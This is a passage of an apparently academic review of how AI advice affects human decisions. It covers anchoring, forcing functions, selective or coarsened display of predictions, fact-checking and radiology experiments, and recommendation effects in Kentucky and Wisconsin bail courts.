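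In another study of 1,232 people, some of the advice was very poor, such as telling participants that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw this advice first anchored on it. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, because bad advice affected them less and they did not shift their estimates away from good advice. Both orders led to more accurate estimates than no advice. The result supports deciding first, but guessing an age takes seconds and requires no search for evidence, so the studies do not test whether an early answer makes an expert stop looking for evidence.

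People who control when they receive advice seem to choose a similar order. Schrah, Dalal and Sniezek (2006), in *No decision-maker is an Island*, let participants decide when to consult an expert while they gathered information. Everyone took the advice, but typically only after finishing more than 75% of their own search. They formed hypotheses before the advice and tested them afterwards. They also used the advice to improve accuracy rather than to save effort.

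### Cognitive forcing and dual-process theory

The idea of making people stop and think came to AI research from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry argued that flaws in thinking cause most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could prevent many of them by learning to notice situations where mistakes are likely and deliberately checking their reasoning. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture might always look for a second. In *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede distinguished forcing functions from education and workplace changes.

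The dual-process theory behind this view divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and relies on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used the theory to explain why AI explanations often fail to prevent overreliance. They argue that most users form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow its recommendations accordingly, rather than analysing each explanation with System 2 as designers assume. An explanation can even strengthen that impression without anyone checking its content. A forcing function interrupts this shortcut at the moment of decision.

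This theory is about effort, so it overlaps only partly with the two reasons for deciding first. A doctor can think hard about an AI's recommendation and still be anchored by it, and even a snap judgment is independent of the AI if the doctor records it before seeing the recommendation.

The medical evidence for forcing strategies is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, but that training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors in another experiment. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial with medical professionals, using cases designed to provoke biased reasoning. Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020) summarises the result as no measurable effect overall, although interviews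 in which doctors thought aloud suggested that the tool improved their reasoning. These interventions tried to correct doctors' own biases. Withholding an AI's answer until the doctor has decided is easier, because it only has to keep out a new source of bias.

### Five designs and the reasons they serve

Designers have turned these ideas into several different interfaces, and only the first in the table reliably serves both reasons.

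| Design | Limits anchoring on the AI | Secures an independent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Record an answer, then revise it | Yes | Yes |
| Wait a fixed time | If the person uses the time to think | No |
| Ask for the advice | If the person examines the case first | Only if the person decides before asking |
| Receive a partial explanation | Only if it leaves out the verdict | No |
| Say why the advice might be wrong | Partly, by reopening the search | No |

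Buçinca and colleagues built the first three for a task about food. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, then had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. In the "update" version, they made both choices alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.

For the two judgments to be independent, the AI must not see the person's answer either. Reif, Larrick and Soll argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) that people who have thought about a decision are more likely to reveal their view when they ask for advice, which can anchor the adviser. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), they report that people who reveal their view gain less from averaging it with the adviser's, because the two then share some of the same errors. A doctor who asks a chatbot "I think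 this is benign, do you agree?" may lose some of the benefit of having decided first.

In the "wait" version, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. They could study the meal during that time but didn't have to, and they recorded no answer before the suggestion appeared. Waiting also can't supply missing knowledge. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a dispute about whether diagnostic errors come mainly from hasty thinking, which more time might prevent, or from other flaws such as gaps in knowledge.

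The "on demand" version showed the suggestion only to participants who clicked a button. Someone can click at once, which makes it an AI-first design, or never click and miss good advice. *They don't Know Better than I do* (Yonah and Kessler, 2021) found a strong preference for self-reliance in five experiments on judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants had to choose between watching the dots and seeing how a group of other people had answered. Although the group was more reliable, 64% watched the dots. They were right 78% of the time, against 96% for those who consulted the group. A request button lets people do both, so it should lead fewer people to miss good advice.

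The other two designs change what people do with advice instead of when they receive it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user must work it out. An aid might highlight the nodule's edge without explaining why it matters. If the screen also shows the recommendation "order a biopsy", the doctor thinks harder about it but still sees it before deciding. Without the recommendation, the design is close to an evidence-only aid, though the AI has still chosen where the doctor looks.

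Asking people to find weaknesses in the advice has the same limit. Ghosh and colleagues tested two such prompts on writing tasks where an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, users had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, say what would happen if a key step changed, or do both. Similarly, a doctor could be required to name a finding that would make a biopsy unnecessary. This may lead the doctor to resume a search that the recommendation had ended, but the doctor's objections are still a response to the AI rather than a second opinion.

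### Costs and replies

Supporters accept that these designs take time. A wait of 30 seconds on each of 80 scans would add 40 minutes to a radiologist's day, and a written judgment could take longer. Huang and colleagues would vary the amount of checking with the task. It could also vary with the user. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a system from Buçinca's group that estimates how much a person will rely on the AI and intervenes more when they are likely to rely on it too much.

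Users also tend to dislike the extra work. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The researchers compare this to education, where students often prefer easy lessons but learn more from demanding ones. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine and law may accept the extra effort, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand it. But busy professionals can also comply without thinking, and Huang and colleagues warn that checks can become a ritual. A doctor who enters "benign" for every scan would meet the software's requirement without making a judgment.

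The most serious objection is that people stick to their first answer. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group made an estimate, saw five other people's and could then revise their own. Another group saw six people's estimates without being told which food they were for. The first group kept their original answer 52.5% of the time, and their final estimates were wrong by 76 calories on average. The second group's average error was smaller, at 66 calories, because they weighted the estimates more evenly.

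Supporters can reply that recording an answer may not cause this. In a second study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel named the food but did not ask for a first estimate. The average error was again 76, which suggests that people form an opinion as soon as they see the question and favour it whether or not they write it down. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants. The result also weakens the case for deciding first, since people who recorded an answer did no better than those who saw the advice immediately.

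Another reply is that the person shouldn't decide how much weight each judgment gets. In the first study, a simple average of a participant's first estimate and the five others was wrong by only 55 calories. An aid could likewise collect the doctor's measurement before showing its own and then average the two. A biopsy and a later scan can't be averaged, so if the doctor and the aid disagree about which to choose, a hospital might instead send the case to a second doctor. Either method would use the first doctor's independent judgment more fully, but would leave that doctor with less control over the decision.

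## The view that recommendations should be shown, in full or selectively

Hiding an AI's recommendation from a doctor, either permanently or until the doctor has decided, withholds information that is often correct. The case for showing it starts from a theorem in decision theory that a rational person who shares the adviser's aim is never worse off, on average, for receiving free information. If showing a recommendation does harm, at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. A designer who knows which one may be able to fix the problem without hiding the advice from everyone.

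### Why free information can't hurt a rational person

Suppose 100 patients each have a nodule, and 40 of the nodules are cancerous. The doctor can't tell which, and considers a needless biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. Without AI, her best policy is to wait in every case, which is right for 60 patients. An AI then flags 30 of the 40 cancers and 12 of the 60 harmless nodules.

| | Cancerous | Harmless | Best choice | Correct decisions |
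|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 | Wait | 60 |
| Flagged | 30 | 12 | Biopsy | 30 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 48 | Wait | 48 |

With the AI, she makes 78 correct decisions instead of 60. If a much weaker AI flagged 20 of the cancers and 24 of the harmless nodules, most flagged nodules would be harmless, so she would keep waiting in every case and still be right 60 times. She can't do worse than before, because she picks the best option for each group and can always keep her old choice.

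The same reasoning works for any number of options and any way of valuing the outcomes. If s is the aid's message, a is an option and u is the value of the outcome, then

Σ P(s) × maxₐ E[u | a, s] ≥ maxₐ E[u | a]

The left side is the average result of choosing the best option after each message, and the right side is the result of choosing one option for everyone.

The guarantee holds only on average. In the example, 12 patients have a needless biopsy they would have avoided without the AI. The guarantee also requires that the doctor know how reliable the flags are. But if the conditions hold, the theorem supports showing everything, since a verdict with its probability and the evidence behind it can't be worse for her than the verdict or the evidence alone.

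Withholding advice can worsen decisions even when neither party could reach a useful conclusion alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If one flags a patient, and the other's result is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%.

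### When people count the same evidence twice

An AI's agreement with a doctor is weaker confirmation when both have read the same scan. A doctor who treats that agreement as independent counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues model the doctor and the AI as each drawing on a common pool of clues. Their measure of overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. They split the effect of showing the AI's estimate into the value of its new information and the harm from misusing it. Showing the estimate makes decisions worse whenever the harm exceeds the value.

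Suppose the doctor is estimating a quantity, such as how fast a nodule is growing. Let b, d and a be the precision of background knowledge, the doctor's own evidence and the AI's estimate, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. For a doctor who ignores the overlap, the expected squared error is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + d + a

If b and d are both 1, the doctor's expected squared error without AI is 0.5. Suppose she then gets help from a weak AI with a precision of 0.5, and she already has four-fifths of its clues. Her error would fall slightly, to 0.493, if she is rational, but rise to 0.528 if she ignores the overlap.

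In this model, showing the estimate always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (b + d)(2λ − 1). In the example, that threshold is 1.2, higher than the doctor's own precision of 1, so an AI precise enough to help her would already do better without her. The table gives the best arrangement at each level of overlap when b and d are equal.

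| Overlap | Weak AI | Middling AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Doctor with AI | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
| 50% to 75% | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
| Above 75% | Doctor alone | Whichever is more precise | AI alone |

The AI alone performs best in the last column only because the doctor misuses its estimate. A rational doctor would always improve on the AI's result. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already has. They have not tested these ideas on people. The model assumes that the doctor gives the AI's estimate its full weight, and a doctor who distrusts the AI would make a smaller error of this kind.

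### When advice replaces the search for evidence

Advice can also worsen the decisions of people who reason perfectly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study advice that arrives before a person decides how much more evidence to gather. Tests and searches take effort, so the person stops when more evidence no longer seems worth it.

In their main example, treatment is worth 3 points to severely ill patients (10% of patients), 1 point to low-risk patients (30%), and −3 points to the other 60%. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 points per patient. When an AI identifies the severely ill perfectly, she treats them without further tests. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the remaining patients, so she neither tests nor treats them. The value of her decisions falls 17.6%, to 0.300 points per patient,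 because she no longer treats the low-risk patients she would have identified by testing.

The doctor is better off. Her testing effort had been equivalent to losing 0.244 points per patient, which left a net value of only 0.120. The theorem still holds for her because she counts that effort, but it fails for the patients, who care only about the decision and so do not fully share her aim.

Chen and colleagues prove that this loss can occur only when there are three or more possible states, so it can't occur when judging whether a statement is true or false. In those cases, as useless advice becomes more informative, decisions can at first get worse, and improve only once the advice is good enough to replace the tests it discourages. The researchers recommend that, after introducing an AI, organisations track follow-up tests and record reviews as well as final decisions.

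### A fact-checking experiment

These models show that advice can do harm, but not how much it does in practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured the effect of advice on fact-checking. Its August 2026 version reports two rounds of an online experiment from 2024. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. Each statement appeared beside an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

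In the first round, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used their answers to estimate V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. They compared V(x) with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability, V(x) |
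|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added a lot when the AI was unsure, but when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

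People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it put at 50%. This only slightly reduced the quality of their own evidence, so it is a weak reason to hide confident predictions. V(x) is roughly bowl-shaped, lowest near the middle and higher towards both ends, so people judge more accurately when they see precise figures than when they see averages. If the AI gives half the statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%, people who see those figures are right about 76% of the time. They would be right about 63% of the time if they saw only the average, about 52%.

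The researchers used V(x) to predict the best division of labour. In a second round, they tested that division and four alternatives, and each participant judged eight statements under each of the five.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI prediction | 68.9% |
| People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI | | 73.3% |
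| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements left to people | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

The best policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its full prediction. Showing the prediction on those remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A prediction of 45% or 60% carries little information, and V(x) is nearly flat in that range. The AI had already decided the statements on which its prediction was informative. Showing predictions helped much more when people had to decide every statement, raising their accuracy by 3.4 points.

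Better ways of combining the two judgments would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical model using both the AI's probabilities and people's own ratings would have been right 75.3% of the time. The result is discouraging, at least on this task, for designs that collect a person's judgment and then average it with the AI's.

The update also estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol alone is right on 86.4% of statements. Assigning people the 13.9% of statements on which they are predicted to do better than Sol would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Showing people every prediction and letting them decide would lower it to 83.0%. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous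 in 12, so Sol's true accuracy is probably higher.

The experiment supports showing the full prediction when a hospital or court must leave the decision to a person. Where automation is allowed, it supports using the AI's predictions mainly to choose which cases people should handle. Both conclusions depend on the task. Amin and colleagues point out that the method assumes people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, an assumption that usually fails when people and the AI share evidence. The overlap was small in this experiment, where the correlation between people's unaided ratings and the AI's was 0.2 or less among true statements and among false ones. It is likely to be larger when a doctor and an AI read the same scan.

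### Earlier evidence from radiology and other fields

In 2023, Agarwal and Moehring ran an experiment with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz in which radiologists assessed cases with and without AI predictions. In some kinds of case, the predictions made diagnoses worse, and withholding them would have improved accuracy. A rational person with two independent sources would give each a weight of 1 in log odds. The radiologists gave their own evidence 0.87 and the AI 0.26, so they mainly underweighted the AI. The fact-checkers mainly overweighted their own evidence, giving it 1.6 and the AI 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, a display that corrects one group's mistake may do little for the other.

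Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found a similar gap between what AI offers and what people gain from it. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone outperformed people alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than both. This fits the fact-checking results, where people improved on the AI only for statements on which its accuracy was close to chance.

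### Showing advice only where it helps

If advice helps in some cases and harms in others, a designer can show it selectively. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing an AI's advice as

value of showing = error rate without the advice − error rate with it

for cases of a given kind. They prove that the best rule is to show the advice wherever this value is positive. If there is a limit on how often the aid can show it, the cases with the highest values come first. Suppose a hospital has these figures for its doctors.

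| Type of scan | Share of scans | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Value of showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small nodules | 30% | 30% | 15% | +15 points |
| No visible disease | 50% | 6% | 4% | +2 points |
| Scarred lungs | 20% | 25% | 33% | −8 points |

Doctors would make errors on 17% of scans if they never saw the AI's advice and on 13.1% if they always saw it. Withholding the advice only for scarred lungs would lower the error rate to 11.5%. If the hospital could show advice on only 30% of scans, it should show it for small nodules. A simpler rule that showed advice on all difficult scans would add errors on scarred lungs, which are difficult but which doctors read less accurately with the AI's advice.

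Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the rule on decisions already recorded in other studies. In a task of spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without AI recommendations and 76% with them. The rule would have shown recommendations on about 30% of emails and raised accuracy to 81%. In a task of identifying objects in noisy images, recommendations raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. The rule would have shown them on 90% of images, for an accuracy of 86%.

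They then tested the rule on 545 new participants, who each classified 20 emails or images with advice on at most six or 14 of them. For half the participants, the rule determined when the advice appeared, and the others requested it themselves. On images, accuracy was 80% with the rule and 77% with requests. On emails, it was 82% with the rule and 83% with requests, which was not a significant difference. Neither study included a group that always saw the advice, so they show only that timing advice by the rule can work at least as well as letting people request it.

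Participants were less likely to follow advice they had not requested. They followed 85% of the predictions that the rule chose to show them, while people who had requested help on the same emails followed 96%. But the people who asked for help were probably less sure of their own answers, so asking may itself have had little effect on whether they followed the advice. The researchers calculate that accuracy with the rule would have been 85% if participants had always followed the predictions they saw.

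The rule also needs data that many organisations lack. To estimate the value of showing advice, they must collect decisions on similar cases with and without it. If the estimates are poor, the aid may show advice in the wrong cases and do more harm than if it showed none.

### Systems that sometimes give no advice

When an AI withholds advice in some cases, people may respond differently to the advice it still gives. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that tested this. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered each question first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. The researchers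 chose these two at random so that any effect would come from the experience of missing advice, not from better advice on the rest. All the advice was sound.

On the last two questions, everyone received advice. The researchers counted how often people switched to the option that the AI recommended.

| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
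| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among less confident people could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to missing advice, so their response seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

For people who considered themselves experts, withholding advice on some cases seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% if the AI always advised, but stayed above 60% if it advised only sometimes. Those who were advised only sometimes also gave correct final answers more often, although the accuracy analysis was exploratory.

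The researchers attribute the increase in acceptance to experts growing tired of comparing advice with their own judgment. Self-described experts did report about 20% less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase, leaving most of it unexplained. The design of the comparison may also have contributed. Where one group got no advice, the other got recommendations that sometimes involved swapping one good option for another, which may have seemed pointless. The researchers found no sign that disagreement with the AI caused the lower acceptance in that group, but they did not test a version in which the extra advice was always useful.

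### Replacing a score with a few categories

A designer can also give less detail in every case. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) examine AI aids that replace a precise score with a few categories, such as "above 50%" and "below 50%". This can't help a rational person, because it only removes information, but it can help someone who gives the AI too little weight.

Suppose an AI puts the chance that an applicant will repay a loan at 55%, and that approving is the right choice above 50%. A loan officer with slight doubts about the applicant sees 55% as barely favourable and refuses. Suppose instead that the screen shows only that the score is above 50%. The average score among such applicants might be 75%, which is enough to outweigh the officer's doubts. The officer then approves the loan, as a rational person would have done after seeing the exact score.

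Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience and reviewed real applications with known outcomes. The specialists made some decisions without AI, some with the AI's exact probability of repayment, and some knowing only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Under Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, 50% was the best threshold. Decisions made with that threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those made with the exact probability, and 6 points more accurate than those made without AI.

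This contradicts the fact-checking experiment, where three levels worked no better than exact probabilities. One explanation is that the loan specialists knew nothing useful beyond the AI's score. Once the researchers took the score into account, the specialists' own assessments did not help predict repayment. Following the AI every time would therefore have been best, so any display that made people follow it more would have helped. The fact-checkers, however, could search the web, and their own judgment was valuable when the AI was unsure.

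The form of the message may also matter. The fact-checkers saw each level as a probability, such as 57%. The loan specialists saw whether an applicant had passed the threshold at which approval became the better choice, so "above 50%" was almost a recommendation to approve. It also hid how close the case was, as a bare verdict would. An officer who knows that the applicant has just lost a job can't tell whether the score was 51% or 95%, and so can't judge whether the job loss should change the decision.

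### What the view assumes

All these designs depend on knowing how accurate the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues used a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers to adjust GPT-4o's probabilities. A hospital that buys a new system may have no comparable record for its own patients, and an update to the model can make an old record misleading. If the screen shows 80% for nodules that are cancerous only 60% of the time, even a doctor who reasons perfectly from that figure can make worse judgments than she would with no advice.

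The designs also need a right answer to score decisions against. Loans have a clear outcome, since people either repay on time or do not, but the lender observes it only for applicants it approved. Whether to order a biopsy depends partly on how the patient weighs the risks, which no database of correct answers contains. A one-time choice, such as whether to merge two companies, provides no error rates from which to estimate the value of showing advice. The theorem still applies to such choices, but a designer cannot use it to find out whether real people meet its conditions.

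Most of this research also assigns no value to a person's own understanding. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy sent more than half the statements straight to the AI, and the researchers found no loss because they counted only correct answers. A newspaper might also want staff who can explain why a claim is false or notice when the AI starts to fail. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can add other aims, such as effort, if they are measurable. Understanding is harder to measure, and it may change as people use the AI. The median participant in the first round finished in 44 minutes, which is too short to show how well people would judge the uncertain cases after years of the AI handling the rest.

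## Whether a recommendation changes decisions beyond the information in it

Most economic models of advice treat it as information, which a person can use well or badly. If a recommendation is only information, it should not change the decision of someone who already knows the prediction behind it. A doctor who knows that a nodule has a 30% chance of being cancerous would make the same choice whether or not the screen added "order a biopsy". Replacing the recommendation with the prediction would then do little good or harm.

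Testing whether a recommendation has its own effect requires a setting where people already have predictions and then start to receive recommendations. Such settings are rare because organisations usually introduce both together. Kentucky courts introduced them separately, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the change to measure the effect of adding recommendations.

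### A change in Kentucky's bail decisions

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug and gun charges who could not raise $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

In the period Albright studied, a court officer phoned the judge within a day of the arrest and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer had already scored the defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions. Another pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the score.

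In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law called for judges to waive money bail much more often. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third. The recommendation covered scores below 14, while one that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The same predictions could have supported either cut-off, so the choice of 14 reflected the legislature's wish to jail fewer people.

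### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Albright analysed more than 130,000 decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 in two ways. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, the rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of roughly 50%.

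The second method looks only at defendants near the cut-off, who had similar scores but received different recommendations. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, because judges also heard that defendants below the cut-off were "moderate" risk and those above it "high" risk, and the high-risk group had more felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate just above the cut-off.

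Both results are upper limits on the effect of the recommendation itself. The law also required the telephone call to include the risk level, which had previously been optional. If some judges used to decide without it, part of the increase came from giving them the prediction for the first time.

Albright estimated how often that happened by comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. Both groups received no recommendation before the law and the same one after it, so a gap between them should come from the risk level alone.

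| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower cut-off, the earlier gap was 80% as large as the later one (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases. The law brought it into the other 20%. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then

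effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

The exact value of L is unknown because the data don't allow it to be separated from the effect of the extra felony convictions. L is at most 8.1 points, its value if the risk level explains the whole 6.5-point gap before the law (6.5 / 0.80). The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. This range doesn't include sampling error, which may be considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law.

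A separate check does not rely on this calculation. In 7% of cases, the defendant faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, meaning no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. A judge could see that such a person was low-risk without hearing the label. Yet judges still waived money bail more often for this group, with the rate rising about 15 percentage points from 66%.

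### Blame as an explanation

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but nobody can find out whether a person in jail would have caused trouble if released. Judges therefore have a reason to be too harsh. A recommendation to release weakens that reason because the legislature shares the blame.

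Suppose a judge expects that requiring money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and considers being blamed for a crime after a lenient decision four times as bad as jailing the defendant. The judge would then waive money bail only if the chance of a crime were below 12.5% (0.5 ÷ 4). If the recommendation halves the blame, the limit rises to 25% (0.5 ÷ 2). The judge would now waive money bail for a defendant with a 20% chance of committing a crime, even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

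The Kentucky data are strong evidence that the recommendation affected decisions in some way beyond revealing the risk level, but much weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Albright could not measure blame in Kentucky, and the direct evidence is anecdotal, such as reports of New York judges saying in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

The rise could have other explanations. Judges may have thought that the legislature had the right to set bail policy, or may have preferred not to give a reason for overriding it. The recommendation may also have conveyed a different kind of information. The label "moderate" places a defendant between "low" and "high" but doesn't show how likely a crime is, so judges could have inferred from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had assumed. That inference would not easily explain the rise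 among obviously low-risk defendants. To isolate the effect of blame, a study would need to vary whether anyone could later see that the judge had gone against the recommendation.

Albright cites two other studies that suggest the effect isn't limited to Kentucky. When US immigration authorities removed recommendations to release detainees, release rates fell by half, although the risk predictions changed at the same time. In the other study, officials miscalculated the sentences that guidelines recommended, and judges' sentences shifted with the errors.

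### When going against advice is costly

A recommendation can also make the consequences of a mistake worse for someone who goes against it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty for such mistakes. The penalty might be an audit or public criticism. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may judge both against what the recommended option would have brought.

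Suppose a needless biopsy has a cost of 1 and a missed cancer a cost of 4. The doctor should order a biopsy when

chance of cancer > cost of needless biopsy / (cost of needless biopsy + cost of missed cancer)

which is 1 / 5, or 20%. Now suppose the aid recommends a biopsy, and missing a cancer against its advice would cost the doctor another 5 in blame. The threshold falls to 1 / 10, or 10%. A doctor who has taken the recommendation into account and puts the chance at 15% will order the biopsy. Waiting would have been better for the patient, with an expected cost of 0.60 instead of 0.85.

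In this example the doctor no longer fully shares the patient's aim, so the theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't rule out harm to the patient. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow recommendations more and never improve the final decisions. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The harm arises because people stop acting on what only they know, such as something the doctor noticed during the examination. It is greatest in uncertain cases, because people who are sure of the answer aren't worried about making a mistake.

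If people follow a particular recommendation too often, the aid could give it less often. It could also display "don't know" when its prediction is least certain, leaving people to use their own judgment. Showing a prediction instead of a recommendation may not be enough, because a doctor can read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. A doctor who misses a cancer after seeing a score of 80% may face as many questions as one who ignored a written recommendation.

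The two models differ on whether this influence is harmful. In the main version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the doctor has the right aims until the recommendation distorts them. In Albright's, judges' incentives are already distorted because the public sees only one kind of mistake. A recommendation can offset that distortion, but only if whoever chooses the cut-off weighs the two kinds of mistake better than the judges do.

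### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky study relies on a change in the law, and other things might have changed at the same time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided this problem by assigning a similar tool almost at random. Court staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout, which the judge could ignore, contained scores for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, a warning flag for violent crime, and a recommendation for or against cash bail.

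In the first 1,891 cases, the printout seemed to have little effect. The judge released about three-quarters of defendants without cash bail in both groups. However, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a slightly updated version of these data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the judge agreed with the recommendations more often after seeing them.

| Judge's decision | Without printout | With printout |
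|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Waived cash bail against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Required cash bail against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Required cash bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The tool made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes almost cancelled out. Agreement with the recommendations rose by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). The final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) also show modest movement towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the printout was available, compared with 58% when it was not.

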